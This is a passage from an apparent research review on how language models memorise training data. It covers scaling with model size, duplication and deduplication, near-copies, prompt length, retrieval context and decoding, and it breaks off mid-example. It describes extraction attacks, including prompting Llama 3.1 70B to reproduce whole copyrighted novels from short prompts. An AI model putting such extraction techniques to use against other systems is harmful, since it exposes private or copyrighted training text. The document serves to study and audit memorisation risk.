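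Carlini and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that careful data preparation and training may reduce memorisation, as OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their data. The second is that small changes in the training data may greatly change what a model memorises. OPT's developers had dropped some of the Pile and added new sources, so some test passages may not have been in the training data. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right without access to OPT's exact training set.

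### Predicting what a large model will memorise

A developer may care less about the overall rate of memorisation than about particular passages, such as a page of medical records. Biderman and colleagues asked whether a small model could be used to predict which passages a larger one would memorise. Their Pythia models are suited to this because all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order.

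For every training sequence, they gave each model 32 tokens and compared the next 32 with the original. The **memorisation score** is the fraction of positions at which the two match:

score = (number of matching tokens) / 32.

In an invented ten-token example, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, including the full stop, so the score is 0.7. Each token is compared only with the token in the same position, so one extra word near the start can greatly lower the score of an otherwise accurate output.

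A sequence counts as memorised only if its score is 1. The scores for the 12-billion-parameter model spike sharply at 1, whereas Biderman and colleagues had expected them to tail off smoothly, as they would if the model had the same chance of getting each successive token right. The spike suggests that many memorised passages continue well beyond 32 tokens, and that the exact cut-off matters less than it might seem.

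The researchers then used each smaller model to predict which sequences the largest would memorise. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the largest also memorised. Recall is the share of the largest model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised.

| Pythia model | Precision | Recall | Implied share of all sequences memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
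| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.33% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.49% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.69% |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.89% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.97% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 1.17% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 1.46% |
| 12B | – | – | 1.62% |

Precision is high throughout, so if a small model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But a developer mostly wants assurance that a passage will *not* be memorised, and that requires high recall. The 1-billion-parameter model misses almost half of what the 12-billion-parameter model memorises. The pattern is the same for GPT-Neo. Based on the overlap counts above, the 125-million-parameter model predicts what the 6-billion-parameter model memorises with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.31.

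The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. Recall divided by precision gives the number of sequences a model memorised as a fraction of the number for the largest model, which memorised 1.62% of all sequences. These results show the effect of size better than the GPT-Neo results do, because they cover eight models instead of four and involve no sampling, though they have no baseline for predictable text. The rate rises by roughly 0.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and somewhat faster among the larger models. Interpolating between the smallest and largest models gives a rate of 1.00% at 1 billion parameters if each tenfold increase adds a constant amount, or 0.76% if it multiplies the rate by a constant. The actual rate is 0.89%, so neither rule fits exactly.

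Testing the large model partway through training works no better. After 23 million of its 146 million training sequences, what the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised predicted its final memorisation with a recall of only 0.50, and recall did not pass 0.9 until 126 million. These figures cover only the sequences seen by the first checkpoint. An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so reaching the first checkpoint takes about 16% of the compute for the full run, while fully training the 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 12% and gives a slightly higher recall of 0.55.

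In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list this problem as still unsolved, among the basic gaps in the understanding of memorisation. They also report that the first Pythia experiments found that a passage's position in the training order made no difference, but that subsequent work with better methods found that models remember text seen later in training better.

### Controlled comparisons and other families

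The GPT-Neo and Pythia studies tested memorisation of text that was already in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, instead inserted known texts, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions, into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256, so differences between texts could not explain the results. When both models were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, the larger one memorised more on every task at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Many of the tasks used the probability a model assigns to a text rather than exact reproduction, so the size effect does not depend on the 50-token test.

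Two other comparisons also found stronger signs of memorisation in larger models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less memorisation in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions. Exact extraction was too rare in the smaller model for a stable comparison, so the study used ROUGE-L, which measures partial overlap by the longest common subsequence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for statistical traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. The traces were much stronger in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model than in versions with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer.

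Model size is a poor guide to memorisation when comparing models from different developers. Chen and colleagues ran the 32-token test on 20 models from six families whose training data is public. Within each family the rate rose with size, but rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained only on code, reproduced almost 10% of the sequences tested, while the first generation of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models had the lowest rates. The third generation of OLMo had lower rates than the second at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

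The *Hubble* experiments support that explanation. When Wei and colleagues kept the inserted texts the same but increased the rest of the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly all tasks. A newer, larger model could therefore have a lower extraction rate than an older one if it was trained on enough additional data.

The training method can matter even more. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained with Goldfish loss, a modified objective that leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage as one unbroken sequence. The developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times and prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens. Neither model reproduced the passages, and ROUGE-L scores stayed at the level for unseen text, so the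 larger model showed no more memorisation than the smaller. This fits the first explanation for the OPT results, that training choices can suppress memorisation, but does not show that they did so in OPT.

### Why larger models memorise more

The simplest explanation for why larger models memorise more is that they have more capacity. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* with 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. Random strings are unpredictable, so any accuracy above chance must come from memorisation. They counted a string as memorised once a model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

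Extraction from real text grows much more slowly than model size. The largest Pythia model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest but memorised only five times as many sequences. Presumably most of the extra capacity goes to learning general patterns, and much of the text not yet memorised is rare or hard to memorise.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorised strings after fewer presentations. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, models learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. The researchers think that one part of the network learns a reusable way to identify strings while another part stores them, and that larger models can pass more information between the two.

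In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that larger models forget less but, unlike the work above, did not find that they memorise faster. Their method splits each change in a model's error on a passage into contributions from the passage itself, from other training text, and from weight decay, a step that shrinks the model's parameters. For often-repeated passages, the other text and the weight decay kept undoing what the model had learned, and this effect was weaker in larger models.

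It is hard to say which account is right. Nguyen and colleagues trained tiny models on random bits, which are very different from language. Eichin and colleagues used real text but followed only 128 sequences per model, and they had to simulate the training updates because Pythia's developers had not released all the necessary data. Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger model needs fewer copies fits either faster learning or slower forgetting. They did show that forgetting matters, because when they inserted texts only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the finished model had not memorised them.

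### Early signs and the strict 32-token test

Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation begins much earlier than exact-match tests suggest. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error on passages the model would later memorise diverged from the error on control passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of training, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in those passages when given the true preceding text.

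Far fewer passages passed the strict test at that stage, because it requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 72% of the time (0.99^32). A passage can therefore be mostly memorised long before it counts as extractable.

A simple classifier using only measurements from step 10,000 correctly sorted 91% of the sequences into memorised and not memorised. But half of the sequences in this experiment were memorised, compared with under 2% of the full training data. If the classifier were right 90% of the time on both kinds of sequence, and 1.6% of the data were memorised, only about 13% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. Memorisation can therefore be partly predicted early in training, but the classifier is not yet a practical way to screen a training set.

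Eichin and colleagues also question whether strict 32-token matching is a robust definition of memorisation. They drew their memorised sequences from lists published by Biderman and colleagues, but could not reproduce the result for 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because different hardware and software produce slightly different numerical results. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and one changed token is enough to fail the test.

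The problem is more serious for individual passages than for overall rates. Eichin and colleagues rechecked only sequences already listed as memorised, so they could detect sequences that no longer passed the test but not ones that newly passed. Some sequences that narrowly failed the original test would presumably pass on different hardware, which would offset part of the drop in the overall rate. The discrepancy also appeared across model sizes, so it is unlikely to have created the size effect, but it does limit how well anyone can predict whether a model will reproduce a particular passage. If the same model, tested again on another machine, reproduces only 80–90% of the sequences it was listed as having memorised, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's recall of 0.795 may be close to the best that an exact-match test allows.

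## The effect of repetition in the training data

Language models are more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in their training data. Carlini and colleagues measured this with the duplication-normalised sample, whose bands cover passages with between 2 and about 900 copies in the Pile. For GPT-Neo, the extraction rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500.

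Passages with only a few copies can be extracted, but rarely. Carlini and colleagues also conclude that models of this size rarely memorise text that occurs once. The bands start at two copies, so they do not test that claim.

### Why repetition has this effect

Training updates the model's weights each time a passage occurs, so a passage with 100 copies gets 100 updates towards the same continuation in each pass through the data. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other text partly undo this in Pythia. The effect of a single occurrence can therefore fade, but repeating the passage reinforces it.

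The updates also get weaker as the model learns. Under the standard training objective, the gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is 0.9 when *p* is 0.1, but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so later copies of a text change the model much less than early ones.

That explains why each extra copy of a single passage has less effect than the last. But a band contains 1,000 passages, and each one either passes or fails the test. The results could form a straight line on a logarithmic scale if passages differed widely in how many copies they needed to pass, with about as many needing between 5 and 50 as between 50 and 500. Some would then pass after two or three copies and others would still fail after thousands, and Carlini and colleagues found examples of both.

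### A steeper curve without prompts

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models reproduce repeated text far more often than in proportion to its frequency in the training data. They had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. On average, a sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

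The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose extra copies raise the probability of each token in a 50-token suffix from 0.9 to 0.95. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix in both cases, so the extraction rate does not change. But the chance of producing it by random sampling rises about 15-fold, from 0.9^50, or 0.5%, to 0.95^50, or 7.7%. Without a prompt, the model also has to produce the beginning of the passage by chance, and repetition makes that more likely too.

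Heavily repeated text is the main concern for anyone who wants to know which training text a model will output unprompted. The prefix test also finds passages the model has memorised but would hardly ever produce on its own.

### Equal counts, different text

Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation did not always rise with repetition in T5, a family of Google models trained to fill gaps in web pages from C4. T5 memorised at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but at most 5.1% of passages with 159 to 196. Each limit is three standard errors from the measured rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers read the passages and found that most of those in the first band were mainly whitespace, which is easy to fill in. Other bands had the same problem to a lesser extent, with many near-copies of the same text.

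Duplication bands can differ in the kind of text they contain as well as in the number of copies. Ordinary prose is seldom repeated word for word hundreds of times, but licences, cookie notices and machine-generated pages often are, and many of these would be fairly easy to predict even if they occurred only once. Some of the rise in the GPT-Neo curve could come from this difference in content.

The examples in the paper show how much content matters. Carlini and colleagues list five passages that the 6-billion-parameter model completed although they occur only two or three times in the Pile. Three are code with an obvious sequence, such as a list of names in which "groupby4_map" and its variants are followed by "groupby5_map", and a fourth is boilerplate code. The fifth, from a consulting firm's website, is a notice about JavaScript followed by a standard equal-opportunity statement. The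 whole passage occurs three times, but the statement is common elsewhere, so the model had many more than three chances to learn the suffix.

They also list passages that the same model failed to complete despite thousands of copies:

| Text | Copies | How the model's output differed |
|---|---|---|
| Apache software licence | 5,526 | An extra comment marker (two slashes) |
| Advertisement for hiring a dumpster | 5,652 | Similar questions in different words |
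| Error message from a web server | 3,556 | A different file path and line number |
| Catalogue entry for the painter J. M. W. Turner | 3,030 | A different ID number |

Most of these texts probably exist in many slightly different versions, and the model produced another version or a mixture. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the Pile. The gap generally widened with repetition and reached 28.4 percentage points at 2,200 copies. The standard test therefore misses a lot of memorised text in the most repeated bands, so the curve is too low there. Predictable text has the opposite effect, and the bands alone do not show which error is larger.

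### Deduplication

Developers can reduce repetition by deduplicating a dataset, which means removing repeated text before training. Simple methods miss a lot of repeated text. The creators of the C4 dataset had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues still found one 61-word passage in it 61,036 times. They developed two more thorough methods.

The first method removes exact copies. It uses a suffix array to find any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in two documents, and cuts the run from one of them. In C4, this removed about 7% of all tokens.

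The second removes near-duplicate documents, and took out about 3% of those in C4. It splits each document into 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) and compares two documents by their Jaccard index, *s*, which is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the program uses MinHash, a technique that condenses each document into a short signature. It flags a pair with probability

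1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450.

This probability is 99.5% for *s* = 0.8, 30% for *s* = 0.7 and under 2% for *s* = 0.6. The program then checks each flagged pair with a more exact comparison and treats the documents as duplicates only if the number of edits needed to turn one into the other is less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

Lee and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Three research groups then compared the original model with the one trained without exact duplicates, each using a different measurement:

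| Measurement | Original C4 | Exact duplicates removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unprompted output copied from the training data (Lee and colleagues) | 1.57% | 0.17% | 9 times |
| Distinct 400-character training sequences in a million unprompted samples (Kandpal and colleagues) | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21 times |
| Passages completed from their prefix, for passages with fewer than 35 copies (Carlini and colleagues) | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3 times |

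Deduplication reduced memorisation on every measure, and Lee and colleagues found that it did not make the models worse at predicting new text. The reduction was smallest on the prefix test, partly because the test supplies the start of the passage and so can find text that the model would rarely produce unprompted. The choice of passages also contributed, since the 3.6% and 1.2% figures leave out the most repeated text.

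Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original C4, but not of those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were extractable significantly more often than those in any group with fewer copies, even though the deduplication should have removed nearly all the copies. The researchers suggest that deduplication methods fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text always miss some duplicates, and that there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. A text with hundreds of exact copies is also likely to have many altered ones.

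### Near-copies

Both the duplication counts and the first deduplication method cover only exact copies. To measure how much this leaves out, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, rebuilt the bands from 32 to 1,024 copies using a version of the Pile with some copyrighted parts removed. They drew 2,000 passages of 100 tokens and searched for fuzzy duplicates, meaning passages of the same length with a few tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one fuzzy duplicate that differed in four tokens or fewer. For 10% of them, these near-copies outnumbered the exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only text that occurred at least twice.

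Near-copies would not matter much if models learned nothing from them about the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much they contribute:

1. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. For each included passage, they also added fuzzy duplicates, then continued training an existing model on the result.
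3. They tested how well the model's probabilities distinguished the included passages from the excluded ones.
4. They repeated the experiment with exact copies, to find how many it took to get the same score.

The exchange rate, ρ, measures how much a near-copy adds to memorisation compared with an exact copy. A value of 1 means it adds as much, and 0 means it adds nothing. With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 in the models tested, which had 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. With half the tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing tokens with ones that preserved the meaning made little difference, so the effect comes mainly from shared wording.

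Common deduplication methods can miss such copies. If a copy of a 100-token document differs in every tenth token, each change alters five of the document's 96 5-grams, so 46 survive. Together the two versions contain 146 different 5-grams, so their Jaccard index is 46/146, or 0.32, and the MinHash formula gives practically no chance of flagging the pair. The exact method fails too, because the longest shared run is only nine tokens. Shilov and colleagues also tested copies with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens, which leaves no shared run close to 50 tokens. These copies had a ρ of 0.83.

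In SlimPajama, a training set whose creators had already removed duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies within 10 edits. They put ρ for these near-copies at 0.6 to 0.8. If the contributions add up, the near-copies have the same effect as another 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies, and the model memorises the sequence as if it occurred about 3,000 times. This estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured ρ at such high counts. But it suggests that the exact counts behind the GPT-Neo curve are often far too low, and that part of the effect Carlini and colleagues attribute to exact copies comes from near-copies.

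### Inserting text a known number of times

Repeated passages are easier to extract across the bands, but this comparison cannot establish how much of the difference repetition causes, because passages with more copies also tend to be different kinds of text and may have more near-copies.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the same model at different points in training, so the passages stayed the same while the number of times the model had been trained on them grew. Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often the model regenerated a sequence, whatever its duplication count. Their comparison between sequences implies a larger effect. If 10 times as many copies means 1,000 times as many appearances in the model's output, doubling the copies should mean about eight times as many (2³). Near-copies and differences in content may explain some of the gap. However, the two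 results are not strictly comparable, because an extra pass also repeats all the other training text.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the texts themselves and deciding how often each one occurs. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. To keep these counts accurate, they also removed 7,540 training documents that matched one of the texts. Random assignment balances the groups in both predictability and any remaining near-copies. Memorisation still increased with the number of copies, so repetition itself must be responsible.

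Two other studies control for predictability directly. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, researchers sorted book excerpts into 12 groups, with between 1 and 128 copies of each excerpt. They first scored every excerpt with a model trained only on web text, then balanced the groups so that none was easier to predict than another. This rules out the problem that distorted the T5 bands. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses invented documents, which no model can have seen before. Models could complete almost none of them before training, but memorised them quickly when trained on them repeatedly. Throughout training, the models completed almost none of the similar invented documents left out of the training data, so they were not simply getting better at predicting this kind of text.

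The controlled experiments also show that exact matching misses the early stages of memorisation. Wei and colleagues tested recent Wikipedia passages on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model's probabilities differed significantly at 4 copies, but an exact-reproduction measure showed a difference only from 16. At 16 copies, the model could also supply a missing personal detail from a biography almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. A low extraction rate in the bottom bands of the GPT-Neo curve is therefore weak evidence that a few copies have no effect.

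The *Hubble* and *Apertus* results show that memorisation also depends on the size of the training set and the training method, so a developer cannot use the GPT-Neo curve to work out how many copies are safe in another model.

The timing of the copies also matters. *Hubble* found that a model memorised more when all the copies were inserted in the last quarter of training than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. The *Apertus* developers saw a possible opposite effect, as text inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens left slightly stronger traces than text inserted during the next 3 trillion. The *Hubble* result is better evidence about ordinary training, because its models clearly memorised the inserted text, whereas the *Apertus* models showed only faint traces and could not recite any of it.

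## The effect of prompt length

Carlini and colleagues also tested how extraction depends on prompt length. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages in the duplication-normalised sample when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. The rate rises roughly with the logarithm of prompt length, so each doubling adds about 10 percentage points.

The introduction to Carlini and colleagues' paper describes extraction as "orders of magnitude easier" with a longer context, but these two rates differ only by a factor of two. The phrase probably goes back to the GPT-2 study, in which Carlini and colleagues used similar words about GPT-2's recall of pi, which improved greatly when the prompt began with "pi is". They also found 273 memorised samples by prompting GPT-2 with web text. GPT-2 could not reliably reproduce any of these from the original prompt, but could reproduce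 nearly all of them from the full text that came before them in the training data. Changing the prompt can therefore greatly affect recall of a single passage. It affects the average over thousands of passages much less, because the model can already complete many of them from 50 tokens and still fails on others with 450.

### Why a longer prompt helps

A short prefix may occur in several texts. Suppose three source files contain the same 50-token copyright notice and then continue differently. Greedy decoding gives only one continuation of the notice, so the model can pass the test on at most one of the files, even if it has memorised all three. A longer prefix that extends back to the file name would distinguish them.

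A longer prefix also makes the model more likely to get each token right, and small improvements compound over 50 tokens. If each token independently had a 97.8% chance of being correct, the extraction rate would be 33%, and a 99.1% chance would raise it to 65%.

The content of the prefix matters as well as its length. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* reports a test on a model trained to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides. With the total context fixed at 100 tokens, the model recalled a passage better when more of the context came from before it. Replacing the text before the passage with unrelated text of the same length almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after it reduced recall less.

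The prefix does not always have to match the training text exactly. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, replaced words in the prefix with synonyms, or names with other names of the same kind. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model sometimes still produced the memorised continuation, and did so more often than after random substitutions.

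### Passage length and better prediction

In the main experiment, long prompts came only from long passages, and long passages might have been easier to memorise. To check this, Carlini and colleagues took passages of 100 to 500 tokens, all with the same number of copies in the training data, and tried a range of prompt lengths on each. At any given prompt length, the extraction rate was almost the same for long and short passages.

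Better prediction explains part of the gain. A model that has seen 450 tokens of a numbered list can continue it more reliably than one that has seen 50, whether or not the list was in its training data. In the uniform sample, GPT-2 XL completed 2% of passages with 950-token prompts, nearly twice its rate with 50-token prompts. This was a gain of only about one percentage point. In the normalised sample, GPT-2 averaged about 6%. If its rate there also doubled, say from 4% to 8%, prediction would account for about 4 of the 32 points that GPT-Neo gained.

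*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* reports that longer prompts, up to 400 tokens, still reveal more memorised passages after discounting common suffixes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the metric discounts a suffix only if the model also assigns it high probability after many unrelated prefixes, as with a stock phrase. The next entries in a particular numbered list are likely only after that list, so they would still count as memorised even if the model were only continuing the pattern.

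Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. They counted a 50-token suffix as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it in one random attempt. The extractable share of the book rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

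They also ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable of its roughly 62,000 suffixes was about ten trillion times less probable than the test's threshold, even with 800-token prefixes. Almost all of the gain from longer prompts on literary prose therefore comes from memorisation. The share due to prediction is probably larger for code and lists.

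### When short prompts work better

Longer prompts do not always elicit more memorised text. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with book excerpts, which they repeated up to 128 times. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the context window, the most text a model can process at once, so every copy started at the same position in the window.

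Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts with 128 copies. In the smaller models, longer prompts from the same starting point reduced recall. Recall fell sharply when the prompt began 64 or 128 tokens into the excerpt. Longer prompts then improved recall but never fully restored it.

Xu and colleagues think the models rely on the first tokens in the window to retrieve the rest. In another experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with random text from other books and prompted the models with 500 tokens from the part they had kept. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.18 on ROUGE-L for excerpts with 128 copies, about the same as for unrelated texts. Without the replacement, it had scored 0.97.

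These results are compatible with the GPT-Neo results. Xu and colleagues list the 2022 study among those that prompt from the beginning of documents, but the 2022 sampling method can select a passage from anywhere in the data. Copies of a licence or a cookie notice probably also appear at many different positions in the training window. Most of the 2022 prompts therefore resemble the prompts that began partway into an excerpt, and longer prompts helped in those cases.

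### The discoverability phenomenon

Some memorisation becomes apparent only under certain conditions, such as a long enough prompt. Carlini and colleagues call this the **discoverability phenomenon**. It gives some protection against attackers, who usually do not have the text that precedes what they want to extract, and it makes accidental leaks less likely. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, rarely output memorised code in ordinary use. Most cases came after long prompts that closely resembled the training data.

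The drawback is that memorisation becomes harder to audit. Developers rarely train models with provable privacy guarantees, so auditors often have to look for leaks afterwards, and without the training data they will undercount them. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a proper audit probably requires prompting with training data, because they knew of no other way to find the less accessible memorised passages. Researchers have since extracted large amounts of text without training prefixes, but they still cannot tell from such a search how much they missed.

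Auditors who have the training data can also underestimate memorisation if their prompts are short. The usual 50-token prefix extracts only about half as much as a 450-token prefix in the normalised sample, and about a sixth as much as an 800-token prefix in *Beloved*.

### Would limiting prompts reduce leakage?

Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could significantly reduce extraction by limiting prompt length, at least until attackers found stronger methods. By their figures, cutting the limit from 450 tokens to 50 would halve the extraction rate for an attacker who already had the preceding text, leaving a third of the sample extractable.

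Limiting prompt length gives less protection in practice because the model's output becomes part of its context. If a 50-token prompt produces 50 correct tokens, the model then has 100 tokens of training text to continue from. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-exact copy of a whole Harry Potter novel from a six-token prompt, and Lemley and Cooper report getting hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence. A company would have to limit the output as well as the prompt. Even that would not stop short extracts when the opening words are the best trigger, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

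A strict limit on prompt length would also make current models useless for much of their work, since people routinely give them whole documents and large amounts of code. Such a limit could reduce leakage of weakly memorised text, but it would do little to protect the best-memorised text.

### Adding other documents to the prompt

The original test gives the model only a prefix. Many products add other text, often by searching a collection for relevant documents and placing them in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

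An early study suggested that adding retrieved documents to the prompt greatly reduces recall. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model 1,000 prefixes of 100 tokens from emails in its training data. They counted an output as a success if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5. The model succeeded 213 times with the prefix alone, 211 times with random characters before the prefix and 203 times with a protective system prompt. With retrieved documents, it succeeded only 33 to 70 times, depending on the collection.

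Satvaty and colleagues later examined the question passage by passage. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B as follows:

1. They drew 50,000 passages at random from the web pages in the Pile and split each into a prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens and a suffix of 32 tokens.
2. They built a collection of 67,655 documents from Wikipedia, PubMed (biomedical abstracts) and Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites).
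3. For each prefix, a search program picked the most similar document in the collection and the least similar one.
4. They calculated the probability of the true suffix after the prefix alone, and again with each document in front of the prefix.

They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above about 1 in 9 million (a natural logarithm of −16). The table shows how many suffixes met this threshold. The last two columns follow from the overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

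| Model | Prefix tokens | Prefix alone | With most similar document | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 317 | 32 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 279 | 17 | 11 |
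| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 16 | 12 |

Prefix length affected extraction far more than the added document did. Lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens multiplied the number of extractable suffixes by 6 to 13, while adding the document changed it by at most about a fifth. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it. Their counts support this for Llama and OLMo with 32-token prefixes, but with 128-token prefixes, the added document enabled the extraction of more suffixes than it suppressed in both models.

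The probabilities also became more stable as the prefix grew. Among Llama's extractable suffixes, adding the least similar document to a 32-token prefix cut the probability by a median of about 29%. Using the most similar document instead cut it by a further 71%. With 128-token prefixes, the reductions were about 3% and 4%.

The chance of reproducing some individual passages changed much more. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama had about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of continuing it exactly. The chance rose to about 1 in 6,700 when the opening was preceded by retrieved text that included a question about a word for someone who loves silence. Falcon's chance of reproducing a notice from an online business directory fell from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 77 billion when the prompt also contained a question about software hosting.

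The threshold is so permissive that a suffix whose probability fell from 90% to 1 in 10,000 would still count as extractable, although users would almost never see it. The study therefore does not directly refute Zeng and colleagues, who looked at what the model actually wrote. They also used a smaller model, a different kind of text and a looser standard for a match, and any of these could explain part of the disagreement. The small median changes with 128-token prefixes are better evidence that retrieval gives little protection once the prompt contains enough of the original text.

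### Isolated prefixes and ordinary use

The isolated-prefix test overstates how often a model will recite its training data to most users, who ask questions in their own words and seldom type 50 consecutive tokens of a training document. Chat products reduce recall further by inserting a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so the model is no longer simply continuing the text. When Satvaty and colleagues put their prefixes in this format, measured memorisation fell in all three models at every prefix length, by much more than when they added documents.

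The test can understate how much a model recalls when someone pastes in several pages of an existing text or a long source file and asks the model to continue it. The model then has far more than 50 tokens of the original to work from, and other documents in the prompt are unlikely to make much difference.

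## Extraction probabilities and near-copies

The standard test gives a model one attempt at each passage, using greedy decoding, and accepts only the exact suffix. Both rules cause the test to miss some memorised text. Carlini and colleagues relaxed each rule separately to measure its effect.

Carlini et al. first replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which extends many partial continuations at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Keeping 100 continuations at each step raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points at most. The two methods gave the same output only 45% of the time, but beam search rarely recovered training text that greedy decoding had missed.

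Carlini and colleagues then accepted an output if it followed the same prompt anywhere in the Pile, which doubled the count for passages with 100 copies. The additional outputs meet Definition 3.1. Searching the whole dataset for every output takes a lot of computation, so they kept the simpler comparison for their other experiments.

On these figures, the decoding method matters much less than the rule for accepting an output. But beam search and greedy decoding each give a single output per prompt. The decoding method matters a great deal in most products, because they sample at random and users can repeat a prompt.

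### How greedy decoding misses probable text

Suppose a model has two candidates for the first token of a continuation, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The memorised passage begins with the less probable token, and after that token the model completes the passage with probability 0.9. After the other token the model has no strong preference, and its best continuation has a probability of only 0.3. The two complete strings then have these probabilities:

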